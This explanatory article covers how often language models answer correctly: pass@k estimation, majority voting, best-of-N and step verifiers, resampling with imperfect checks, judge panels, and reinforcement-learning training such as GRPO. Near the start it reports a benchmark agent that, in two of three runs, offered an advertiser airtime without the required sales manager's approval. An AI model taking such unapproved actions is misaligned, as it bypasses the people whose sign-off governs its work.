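# Making language models more often correct: training on rewards and preferences compared with checking answers at inference time

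## What it means for a model to be right some of the time

A large language model writes text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Because of these random draws, the same model can answer a question correctly the first time and wrongly the second. Much of the research on making models dependable therefore studies how often a model solves the problems it can sometimes solve, and how to make it succeed more often. Developers can train the model further, on rewards or on preferences between answers, or they can draw several answers at the time of use and use a check to choose among them.

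The unevenness is easy to see in agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a day's work in simulated organisations. In one task, the agent is a television programming director. A network broadcast displaces a local show, and the agent must not offer the show's advertiser a new slot before the sales manager agrees. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this task three times, passing every check once and offering the airtime without approval twice. The agent's instructions were identical each time, and the runs differed because of random sampling by the agent and by the language models playing its colleagues.

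### The success rate of a single problem

Researchers call a model a policy when they treat it as a probability distribution over whole answers to a given prompt. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The policy's success rate on a problem, p, is the total probability of all the correct answers, which is also the chance that one sampled answer is correct. The base model is the policy before the training under discussion. A verifier is anything that scores or accepts an answer, such as a proof checker, a set of unit tests, an answer key, or another model acting as judge.

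A reward is the score that an answer earns during training. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest arrangement, in which the reward is 1 if the verifier accepts the answer and 0 if it does not. The average reward on a problem then equals p, as long as the verifier makes no mistakes.

The value of p depends on both the model and how the software samples from it. The main sampling setting is temperature, which spreads probability over more tokens when it is high and concentrates it on the most likely token when it is low. At temperature zero the model gives the same answer every time, so p is either 0 or 1. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, measured how p changes with temperature, typically drawing 1,500 answers per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. For nearly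 every question, p either started at 1 and fell as the temperature rose, or started at 0, rose to a peak and then fell. In the second case, the model's answer at temperature zero is wrong, so it can answer correctly only when sampling includes some randomness.

Length limits also affect how often a model is right, because an answer cut off before it reaches a final result counts as wrong. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, ran a small reasoning model with a cap of 8,000 tokens per answer, and 30.6% of its answers hit the cap. With a cap of 32,000 tokens, the share fell to 5.6%, so the lower cap explained part of the model's apparent inability.

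### From one attempt to several

Take a problem with p = 0.2. One attempt fails with probability 0.8. If the attempts are independent, two of them both fail with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and ten all fail with probability 0.8^10, about 0.107. At least one of the ten therefore succeeds with probability 0.89. For any p and any number of attempts k, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

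The average of this quantity over a set of problems is pass@k, also called coverage. When k = 1, this is the average success rate, pass@1.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced OpenAI's early programming model Codex, made the metric standard. The paper includes three short programming problems on which Codex had success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Ten attempts almost guarantee a solution to the first problem and give about an 84% chance of solving the second, but only a 5% chance of solving the third. A hundred attempts raise the chance on the third to 39%.

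Nobody observes p directly. An experimenter draws n answers to a problem, counts the c correct ones, and has to estimate from there. For pass@1 the estimate is just c/n. For pass@k it is tempting to put c/n into the formula in place of p, but Chen and colleagues showed that this is biased, and the bias runs downwards. The curve (1 − p)^k is convex, so guessing p slightly too low inflates the computed chance of failure by more than guessing it equally too high reduces it. Their unbiased estimator is

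1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k answers that contain no correct one. Suppose 3 of 20 answers are correct and k = 10. There are 184,756 ways to pick ten answers from the twenty, and 19,448 of those groups miss all three correct ones, so the estimate is 0.895. Plugging in c/n = 0.15 would have given 0.80. Experimenters apply the estimator to each problem and then average; Chen and colleagues drew 200 answers per problem for values of k up to 100.

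According to *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), the estimator requires the n answers to be independent draws for the same prompt and n to be reasonably large relative to k. The paper criticizes evaluations that take one submitted program and count its test cases as the n attempts, which does not estimate pass@k.

Even pass@1 needs repeated sampling. On a benchmark of 500 problems, all with p = 0.2, two runs of the same model would commonly differ by two or three percentage points by chance, as much as many of the improvements that papers report. Yet according to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), pass@1 is too often estimated from a single run.

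### Why averages hide difficulty

Very different models can score 20% on a benchmark, as the three imaginary cases in the table show. The last column gives pass^k (with a caret, unlike pass@k), a stricter measure that counts the share of problems on which all k attempts succeed. For a single problem, the chance of this is p^k.

| Make-up of the benchmark | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
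| Every problem has p = 0.2 | 20% | 89% | 0.8% |
| Half have p = 0.4, half have p = 0 | 20% | 50% | 3.2% |
| A fifth have p = 1, the rest have p = 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |

If p = 0.4 on half the problems and 0 on the rest, ten attempts solve nearly all of the first half and none of the second, so pass@10 is about 50%. If the model either always or never solves each problem, more attempts change nothing. For a given pass@1, pass@k is highest when all problems are equally difficult, because each increase in p adds less to the chance of at least one success than the increase before it. If we know only that pass@1 is 20%, pass@10 could be anywhere from 20% to 89%.

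Real models differ in this way. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave agents 507 office tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, with 20 attempts at each. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and the open-weight model Kimi-K3 had almost the same pass@1, 58.31% and 57.37%, but their pass@20 was 71.01% and 93.89% respectively. Astra solved 231 tasks on every attempt, 129 on some attempts and 147 on none. Kimi-K3 solved 68 on every attempt, 408 on some and 31 on none. Astra is the better choice for a user who wants the same result each time, but a user who can run a task twenty times and recognise a good result would complete many more tasks with Kimi-K3.

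The best agent that Barres and colleagues tested shows the same spread in a smaller experiment. It solved 68.2% of tasks on a single run. If every task had been equally hard, three runs would have produced at least one success on about 97% of tasks and three successes on about 32%. The measured figures were 84.0% and 50.0%.

Very hard problems also determine how pass@k grows when k is large. On any one problem, the chance that all attempts fail shrinks exponentially. With p = 0.5, it is 0.1% after ten attempts. But if a benchmark's success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance of failure after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), which is 9% after ten attempts and still 1% after a hundred. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) derived the general rule in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. If the density of problems near p = 0 behaves like p^(b − 1), the average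 chance of failure shrinks in proportion to k^(−b), and, under mild conditions, this slow decline appears only when the density has that shape. They confirmed on 128 mathematics problems that the chance of failure falls exponentially on each problem but more slowly on average. Extrapolating from the average success rate alone will therefore give the wrong pass@k, usually one that is too high.

A count of zero successes is also weaker evidence of inability than it seems. A task with p = 0.05 goes unsolved in 20 attempts 36% of the time, so Astra may well have been able to solve some of its 147 unsolved tasks. Yang compares a prompt with p = 0.01 and one with p = 0.0001. In 256 attempts, the model solves the first with probability 0.92 and the second with probability 0.025, though in a single run it would very likely fail both. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's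 models* (2025), whose title is out of date for newer models, explains roughly how such low rates arise. If a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, p is about one in a thousand, and the model needs 709 attempts for an even chance of at least one success. If p is a little smaller, no practical number of attempts can distinguish it from zero with much confidence.

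### Being able, being reliable, and being able to tell

A model's ability to produce a correct answer at all is different from its likelihood of doing so on the first attempt, and both are different from someone's ability to tell which of its attempts is correct. Chen and colleagues measured all three on a version of Codex with extra training, using 164 programming problems. With one answer per problem, the model solved 37.7% of them. With 100 answers per problem, at least one was correct for 77.5% of them. When the experimenters picked one of the 100 without running the tests, by taking the answer with the highest average log-probability per token, they solved 44.5%. For another 33% of the problems, the model had written a correct program but this method did not pick it.

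In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) found a wider gap in mathematics, where no unit tests were available. When they increased the number of answers per problem from 100 to 10,000, a small Llama model's coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, but their best result from choosing an answer by voting or with a trained scorer rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%.

Coverage is also meaningful only when k, the number of attempts, is stated. Brown and colleagues note that any model that gives every possible text some probability will reach perfect coverage with unlimited attempts. Yue and colleagues add that in mathematics a wrong argument can reach the right final number. Researchers still disagree about how much a success at large k reveals about a model's ability.

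It is often hard to tell good attempts from bad ones. In the office tasks of Li and colleagues, two thirds of failed attempts ended cleanly, had changed some record, and showed no error in the last tool response. Only a comparison with the correct final state of the database exposed them. Barres and colleagues asked five models to grade workdays without the list of checks, and four missed more than half of the failures. In that setting, rejecting an attempt also cannot recall an email it has already sent to a customer.

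### Changing the success rate or choosing among attempts

Training changes p, the probability that a single answer is correct. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), for instance, might raise p on a problem from 0.2 to 0.6, so that users get a correct first answer 60% of the time without a verifier. Inference-time selection leaves p at 0.2, but draws ten answers and submits one. It submits a correct answer 89% of the time if the verifier is perfect and 20% of the time if the verifier is no better than choosing at random. Between those figures, the result depends on how well the method chooses, whether it takes a vote or uses best-of-N, which submits the highest-scoring answer. The developer trains the model once, while selection requires the computation for ten answers at every use. Selection cannot help on a problem where p is 0.

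Training also has side effects because it changes the probabilities of all the model's answers, not only those to the problems at hand. The usual measure of this change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a given prompt, each answer has a ratio of its probability under the trained policy to its probability under the base model, and the KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over answers sampled from the trained policy. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Swapping the two models can change the value, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

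In the p = 0.2 example, suppose training raises the success rate to 0.8 without changing the relative probabilities among the correct answers or among the wrong ones. The divergence is then 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.2) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.8), or about 0.83. A real model has too many possible answers to sum over, so developers estimate the divergence from samples.

Many training methods subtract a multiple of the divergence from the reward. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) explain that this is meant to keep the policy within the range of what a reference model, often the base model, could produce. This limits drift in the model's language, the loss of earlier skills, and overfitting to a flawed reward. The penalty is largest when training favors answers that the base model rarely gives. Making success certain on a problem with p = 0.2 requires a divergence of at least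 1.6, compared with at least 13.8 if the base model succeeds once in a million attempts.

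## Choosing among several answers at inference time

A developer who samples several answers and submits one needs a rule for choosing. The simplest rule is to pick the most common answer, which requires no verifier. Other methods score every answer and take the highest-scoring one, resample until an answer passes a check, or use a verifier of reasoning steps to decide which partial solutions the model should continue.

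### Majority voting

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced voting under the name self-consistency. The model writes out its reasoning and a final answer several times, at a temperature above zero. The software extracts the final answers and submits the most common one, ignoring the reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Google's PaLM model solved 56.5% with a single answer at temperature zero and 74.4% with a vote over 40 sampled answers.

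Voting works when the wrong answers differ from one another. Wang and colleagues suggested that different correct lines of reasoning reach the same answer, while mistaken ones tend to reach different answers. As the number of votes grows, each answer's share approaches its probability under the model, so the most probable answer wins. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.2 and no wrong answer has a probability above 0.1, a large vote is almost always right. But if one wrong answer has a probability of 0.3, a large vote is almost always wrong, and taking more samples makes the error more likely.

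This is why voting stayed far below coverage when Brown and colleagues tried it on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reanalyzed their answers and found that voting levels off near 43% while coverage reaches 98%. For most of the problems in that gap, the model produced a correct answer, but too rarely for it to win the vote.

Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model assigned to its own text. This made almost no difference, because the model assigned similar probabilities to its right and wrong solutions. Finding a rare correct answer therefore requires some other signal. Voting also requires answers that software can match, so it works better for numbers and multiple-choice letters than for programs or essays.

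### Scoring every answer

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) had already trained a model to supply such a signal. They first taught a generator to imitate worked solutions (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), stopping after two passes through the data because further training made its answers too alike. The generator then wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and a script marked a solution correct if its final answer matched the key. A second model, the verifier, learned from these examples to predict the probability that a solution is correct. For each test problem, the system generated 100 solutions and submitted the one the verifier scored highest (best-of-N with N = 100).

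On GSM8K, a 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier did slightly better than a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model giving one answer, so the verifier helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger. It gave no benefit when the training set was small. Pairing a large generator with a small verifier worked much better than the reverse, which Cobbe and colleagues took as a sign that the verifier may often rely on fairly coarse cues instead of checking the reasoning.

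Their results also gave early evidence that a large N can hurt accuracy, which rose until the verifier had about 400 solutions to choose from and then began to fall. A solution can earn the top score because it is right or because the verifier overrates it, and a longer search turns up more overrated solutions. Iyengar showed that as N grows, the success rate of best-of-N approaches the share of correct answers among those with the very highest scores. A verifier that is good on average can still be poor at that extreme. For example, a score that combined many weak verifiers picked correct answers to 86–93% of MATH-500 (a 500-problem subset of MATH), against about 81% for selection by language-model judges. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same score picked correct answers to only about 43% of the questions, fewer than a single call to one judge did.

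Combining scores with votes is a partial remedy. Cobbe and colleagues let only the highest-scoring solutions vote, and found that with 100 solutions, limiting the vote to the top three to five worked best. *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of combining scores and votes, using 32 answers per problem from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. Weighted voting adds up the scores of all solutions that share a final answer. Pessimistic verification averages those scores and subtracts a penalty that shrinks as more solutions agree. The table gives the percentage of problems solved; AIME is an American school mathematics competition.

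| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 67.0 | 51.9 | 62.1 | 56.9 |
| Majority vote | 83.4 | 66.6 | 67.0 | 63.5 |
| Best-of-32 | 79.1 | 60.8 | 64.1 | 63.9 |
| Weighted vote | 85.6 | 68.8 | 67.5 | 65.0 |
| Pessimistic verification | 85.5 | 69.1 | 67.8 | 65.6 |

Montgomery and colleagues found that plain best-of-N did worse than voting on all three mathematics sets, and that methods combining the two did better than either on every set. Their verifier was a small model that read each solution once and returned a number, which added 2% to the computation. A verifier that writes out its reasoning before judging used over 50% more computation than generating the solutions did. At practical compute budgets, generating more answers was a better use of that computation, but the reasoning verifier did better at large budgets.

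Correct answers to problems a model rarely solves still seem to contain valid reasoning that a verifier could identify. Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions with correct final answers, including some to problems the model seldom solved, and judged the reasoning valid in 96 of them.

### Checking the steps

A verifier trained on final answers learns that a failed solution contains a mistake, but not where. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) paid people to label individual steps as positive, negative or neutral, up to the first mistake. The resulting dataset has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. To get more from each label, they mostly showed people solutions that the current verifier rated highly despite a wrong final answer.

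The verifier trained on these labels, called a process reward model, estimates the probability that each step is correct. A solution's score is the product of these probabilities, so a twenty-step solution whose steps all get 0.98 scores only 0.67.

Lightman and colleagues generated 1,860 solutions per problem with a model built on GPT-4. Choosing among them with a verifier that scored each step solved 78.2% of 500 MATH problems, and its lead over voting and over a verifier trained on final answers widened as the number of solutions grew. On 234 questions from exams newer than the model's training data, with 100 solutions each, the step verifier reached 72.9%, the final-answer verifier 63.8% and voting 61.3%. The comparison between the two verifiers is imperfect because they were trained on different sets of solutions. In a smaller experiment that used identical solutions, with labels from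 the large step verifier instead of humans, training on step labels still clearly outperformed training on final answers.

Step scores are available before a solution is finished, so software can also use them to steer the search. *Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling* (2026) describes the most common procedure, beam search:

1. The model writes several possible next steps for each partial solution it has kept.
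2. The verifier scores all the extended solutions.
3. The software keeps the best few and discards the rest.
4. These stages repeat until the solutions are complete or reach a length limit, and the software submits the one with the highest accumulated score.

In the experiments of *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), the software keeps four partial solutions and the model writes up to twelve continuations of each, so the verifier picks four out of up to 48 at every step. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes two alternatives to this method. Best-first search always extends the partial solution with the highest score, wherever it is in the search tree. Monte Carlo tree search picks a promising partial solution, extends it, estimates its value, often by completing the solution, and uses that estimate to update the scores of the steps that led there.

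Guided search avoids finishing hopeless solutions, but it relies on the verifier many times per problem. Suppose that at each of ten steps there is a 95% chance that at least one sound partial solution survives the cut. The chance that one survives to the end is then about 60%, and the software cannot recover a solution it has discarded. Independent sampling avoids this loss because it never discards partial solutions. Consistent with this, *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that beam search beat repeated sampling when the number of solutions was small but fell behind when it was large. The problem was worse on harder questions and on questions unlike the verifier's training data. The comparison counted only completed solutions, although beam search wrote eight candidates for every one it kept, so beam search would have compared even less favorably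 at equal computation.

### Resampling until an answer passes

Unit tests and proof checkers usually return a verdict, not a score. The natural procedure is to draw answers one at a time, submit the first that passes, and give up after N attempts. Iyengar derived how often this succeeds. Let τ be the verifier's true-positive rate, the probability that it accepts a correct answer, and let f be its false-positive rate, the probability that it accepts a wrong one. A single sampled answer is both correct and accepted with probability

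a = τp

and it passes, rightly or wrongly, with probability

s = a + f(1 − p)

The procedure succeeds on the third attempt, say, if the first two answers fail the check and the third is correct and passes, which has probability (1 − s)² × a. Adding up these probabilities for every attempt from the first to the Nth gives a geometric series, whose sum is

(a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N)

The part in brackets is the chance that at least one answer passes. The fraction a/s is the verifier's precision on this problem, the share of passing answers that are correct. Extra attempts raise only the bracketed part, so the chance of success cannot exceed a/s. Drawing all N answers first and picking at random among those that pass gives the same chance.

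If 20% of a model's answers are correct (p = 0.2), and a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, then 18% of all answers are both correct and accepted (a = 0.18). The verifier accepts 26% of all answers (s = 0.26), so about 69% of the accepted answers are correct (a/s ≈ 0.69).

| Attempts allowed | Submits a correct answer | Submits a wrong answer | Submits nothing | Coverage |
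|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 8% | 74% | 20% |
| 3 | 41% | 18% | 41% | 49% |
| 10 | 66% | 29% | 5% | 89% |
| No limit | 69% | 31% | 0% | 100% |

With more attempts, coverage keeps rising towards 100%, but success levels off at 69%. The extra attempts produce answers to questions that would otherwise go unanswered, and 31% of those answers are wrong however many attempts there are.

The ceiling depends heavily on how hard the problem is. Among passing answers, the ratio of correct to wrong is the original ratio, p/(1 − p), multiplied by τ/f. For this verifier τ/f is nine, so at p = 0.2 the ratio rises from 1:4 to 9:4. At p = 0.02 it rises from 1:49 to 9:49, and the ceiling drops below 16%. For a 95% ceiling at p = 0.2, a verifier with τ = 0.9 would have to accept no more than about 1.2% of wrong answers.

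False negatives do less damage than false positives. If f = 0, the formula reduces to 1 − (1 − τp)^N, and a verifier that rejects a tenth of correct answers still allows 86% success after ten attempts. Some checks reject correct work quite often. When Brown and colleagues ran the tests for 122 competitive programming problems on solutions known to be correct, at least one solution failed for 35 of the problems.

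The derivation assumes that attempts at a problem are independent, and Iyengar notes that it ignores near-duplicate answers. It applies to one problem at a time, so a benchmark's result is the average over its problems.

### A weaker model with more attempts

Repeated sampling might let a cheap model with many attempts replace an expensive one. The best-known evidence comes from Brown and colleagues, who used SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues from GitHub. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct resolved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with 250, when the best single-attempt system resolved 43%. Five attempts with this model resolved more issues than one attempt with GPT-4o, at under a third of the price. These figures measure coverage, the share of issues for which at least one attempt passed the benchmark's own tests. Someone with a new bug to fix has no such tests for picking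 out a successful attempt, and the benchmark also counts a faulty fix as a success if it passes the tests.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) used the tests that come with two sets of programming problems as the verifier, and counted a program as correct only if it also passed much more thorough tests that other researchers had written later. The two sets were HumanEval, the 164 problems that Chen and colleagues used for Codex, and MBPP, which is similar. Both come with only a few tests per problem. Stroebl and colleagues drew at least 200 programs per problem for HumanEval and 50 for MBPP, from models of very different strength. One incorrect program was meant to return the positive numbers in a list but converted decimals to integers. It passed the original tests because they contained only integers.

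The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing programs that were wrong. Even with unlimited resampling, a weak model succeeds at most as often as its passing answers are correct. If a strong model's success rate on a single attempt is higher than that, the weak model can never match it. With the verifier in the worked example, a model with p = 0.2 and unlimited attempts is still right less often than a model that is right 75% of the time on one attempt. Several of the tested models could not match GPT-4o's single-attempt success rate, however many times they resampled.

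The limit depends on both the model and the tests. Stroebl and colleagues found that a subset of problems with poor tests caused much of the effect, so better tests would raise the limit. They used tests written by people, and how the result would change with tests written by a model remained an open question.

Iyengar repeated the analysis with 17 models on HumanEval. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. These percentages are values of f, the share of wrong answers that pass. A higher f for the stronger model doesn't contradict Stroebl and colleagues' main comparison, which concerns the share of passing answers that are wrong. A strong model's mistakes are subtler and pass more easily, but it makes fewer of them. If the weak model has p = 0.1, the strong one has p = 0.9, and the tests accept every correct program,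 about 12% of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, compared with about 3% of the strong model's.

For verifiers that give scores, Iyengar found that the rise in f comes largely from where the threshold is set. At a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models accepted more wrong answers from a large Llama model than from a small one. The difference disappeared when Iyengar set a separate threshold for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, but unit tests have no threshold to adjust.

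### When a wrong answer costs something

Benchmarks usually score wrong and missing answers the same, but in real use a faulty program that passes its tests may do more harm than no program. Stroebl and colleagues assigned a reward of 1 for a correct program, 0 for no program, and a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 for a wrong program that passed the tests. They looked for the number of attempts that gave the highest average reward. With a penalty of 4, the best number was five or fewer for all four models, even though the researchers treated computation as free. With a high enough penalty, the best number was zero, so it was better not to use the model.

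The limit on useful attempts arises when problems differ in difficulty. On a single problem, precision does not change with N, so if one accepted answer is worth having on average, further attempts at getting one are worthwhile too. Using the same verifier as before, suppose half the problems have p = 0.9 and half have p = 0.02, and that a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1. The average reward per problem is 0.36 with one attempt, 0.40 with up to two and 0.38 with up to three, and it falls towards 0.14 as more attempts are allowed. The first two attempts produce an accepted answer for nearly all the easy problems. After that, almost every accepted answer comes from a hard problem, where most accepted answers are wrong.

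Stroebl and colleagues saw this split between easy and hard problems in their data. The effect varied a lot between models, for reasons they could not identify. With more attempts, the share of false positives rose steeply for Llama-3.1-70B but only gradually for the Code Llama models. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found the same tendency in mathematics. Human experts re-marked answers that a verifier had accepted, and found that these were wrong more often when the model had needed more attempts before one passed. Language-model judges doing the same re-marking underestimated the problem.

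A selector can therefore do better by sometimes declining to answer. In the worked example, submitting a passing answer is worthwhile only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than 2.25 times the benefit of a correct one. A developer can also make the check stricter, which lowers f but usually lowers τ as well, so the system answers less often. Whether this helps depends on how many attempts remain. Iyengar studied an agent fixing software issues, with a language model that estimated whether each fix was correct. When the agent had one attempt per issue, submitting every fix resolved 32.5% of the issues. Submitting only fixes with an estimate above 0.5 resolved 25.1%, because the filter rejected some correct fixes and the agent could not try again. With four or more attempts per issue, a strict filter was the better choice. It might also be the better choice with one attempt if a bad fix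 would seriously harm the user.

The best settings depend on the model, the tasks and the verifier, so Iyengar recommends measuring all three on a small labelled sample before choosing settings. Settings chosen this way came within 0.8 percentage points of the best possible choice on new tasks. Every fixed rule in the comparison, such as always using the strongest model, fell at least 2.5 points short of the best choice in at least one case.

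### Asking several judges

If one language-model judge is unreliable, an obvious fix is to ask several and take a majority. This would work very well if their errors were independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. With an average correlation φ between the judges' errors, k judges are worth about

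k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent ones. The measured correlation was 0.391, which makes nine judges worth 2.18, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time; independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. The panel scored 72.0%, against 71.8% for its best member, and on two related datasets the best member beat the panel.

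Kohli found an equally low figure, 2.0, when the judges compared pairs of answers to ordinary prompts, which suggests that the low figure is not just a result of people often disagreeing about such sentences. A more recent comparison, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), includes 83 cases in which a decision model called Jev was confidently wrong. The middle verdict of three strong language models repeated Jev's error in 82 of them. Some of these apparent errors may be mistakes in the labels, but juries did not clearly beat the best single judge on the full sets either.

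Extra judges can even make selection worse. Iyengar's data include 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems, and a third of them convinced at least six of eight judges. A majority vote turns an answer that convinces most judges into one that passes almost every time. It does the same for correct answers, so the outcome depends on which kind gains more. Let T₁ and F₁ be the true- and false-positive rates of one call to a judge, and T_k and F_k the rates for a majority of k calls. The ceiling a/s falls exactly when

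F_k / F₁ > T_k / T₁

since the odds that a passing answer is correct depend on the ratio of the two rates. In one of Iyengar's constructed examples, every judge accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects the other 10%, so more votes change nothing there. Of the wrong answers, 60% are persuasive and pass each call with probability 0.75, and the rest pass with probability 0.05. One call accepts 47% of wrong answers and a very large panel accepts 60%. At p = 0.4, the ceiling falls from 56% to 50%.

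The measurements show both outcomes. On MATH-500, replacing one judge call with a majority vote of nine raised the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5% and of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, a larger proportional rise. The ceiling fell on 61% of the problems, though average success barely changed. On GPQA, where the judges' mistakes were less uniform, nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised success by 4.8 points with 64 candidate answers.

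Answers from different models can also share weaknesses. Iyengar found a correlation of 0.80 between the success rates of a Llama and a Gemma model across MATH problems. Mixing answers from both models added 1.6 points, compared with the about 5 points expected if their failures were independent.

### Exact checkers and confidence in one answer

All these ceilings come from false positives, and some checkers, such as Lean's, have practically none. Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians can write theorems and proofs, and its core program accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. When f = 0, the ceiling a/s is 1 for any p above zero, so more attempts always help, and the argument that a weak model can never catch up with a strong one no longer applies. Brown and colleagues found that a small Llama model with many attempts solved more of 130 formal problems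 than GPT-4o did with one.

An exact check also gives assurance about a particular answer that doesn't depend on the model's success rate, p. A high success rate describes a model's answers as a group. If p = 0.99, one answer in a hundred is wrong, and the user can't tell which from the rate alone. An imperfect verifier adds evidence about the particular answer, but the confidence it justifies still depends on p. The same verdict justified 69% confidence in the worked example and 16% on the harder problem. A Lean proof that passes is equally trustworthy whether the model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts or every time, so the user doesn't need to know anything about the model, its training or the number of failed attempts.

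Lean guarantees only the statement as written in Lean, which may differ from the theorem someone had in mind. If the assumptions accidentally contradict each other, for instance, anything follows from them and the proof is worthless. A formula copied from a textbook may also mean something different in Lean, where subtracting 3 from 2 in the natural numbers gives 0. A person who relies on the proof therefore has to read the formal statement and its definitions, and confirm that the proof adds no further assumptions. That is usually far less work than reading the proof.

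## How training on a correctness reward raises the success rate

A developer can also use a verifier before releasing a model. The verifier marks the model's answers to practice problems, and the developer then adjusts the model's weights to make answers like the correct ones more likely.

### Fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers

In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the model writes several answers to each training problem, and the developer discards those the verifier rejects and fine-tunes the model on the rest, as if they were human-written solutions. Expert iteration repeats the process, with each improved model writing the answers for the next round. STaR (the Self-Taught Reasoner) is a well-known version that trains on the written reasoning behind each correct final answer.

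If a model perfectly fitted the answers kept for a problem, it would reproduce the base model's distribution with the wrong answers removed, so p on that problem would be 1. But the developer already has those answers and wants to raise p on new problems. How much p rises on those depends on how well the training generalizes.

The method also favours easy problems. With 20 attempts at each, a problem with p = 0.9 yields about 18 examples, while one with p = 0.02 yields none about two-thirds of the time. Capping the number of examples per problem reduces the imbalance, but problems with no correct attempts still contribute nothing.

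*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used rejection sampling as one stage in building its R1 reasoning model. A partly trained version generated candidate answers, and the developers kept the best ones and added examples of other kinds of tasks. The resulting set had about 800,000 examples, according to an updated version of the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024).

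### Policy gradients

Rejection sampling throws away the wrong answers, although they contain information about the mistakes a model tends to make. Policy-gradient methods can use both kinds. The gradient of p, written ∇p, is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the success rate fastest. Nobody can calculate it directly, because p is a sum over every possible answer y of its probability π(y) times its reward r(y). But the change in π(y) equals π(y) times the change in its logarithm, so

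∇p = the average of r(y) × ∇log π(y) over answers sampled from the policy

To estimate this average, a computer calculates the weight change that would make each sampled answer more likely, multiplies each change by that answer's reward, and averages the results. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the wrong answers add nothing to the average, so one step of this method is the same as one step of fine-tuning on freshly sampled correct answers.

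If the developer subtracts a baseline from every reward, wrong answers also affect the update. Subtracting a constant leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because probabilities sum to 1 and the average of ∇log π(y) is therefore zero. A good constant makes the gradient estimate much less noisy. With the success rate p as the baseline, a correct answer has weight 1 − p and a wrong one has weight −p. At p = 0.9, the weights are 0.1 and −0.9, so the update mostly makes the occasional mistake less likely. An answer's reward minus the expected reward is called its advantage.

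### GRPO step by step

An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network to predict the expected reward. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does without that network and uses the average reward of several answers to the same problem. *DeepSeek-R1* gives the objective, and Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, sets out the training loop:

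1. The developer takes a batch of problems.
2. The current policy writes a group of G answers to each problem, and the software records the probability of every token.
3. The verifier gives each answer a reward.
4. The software subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives the answer's advantage.
5. The optimiser raises the probability of the tokens in answers with positive advantages and lowers it in answers with negative advantages, in proportion to their size.
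6. The updated policy writes the answers for the next batch.

Suppose two answers in a group of eight are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58. The two positive advantages and the six negative ones sum to zero.

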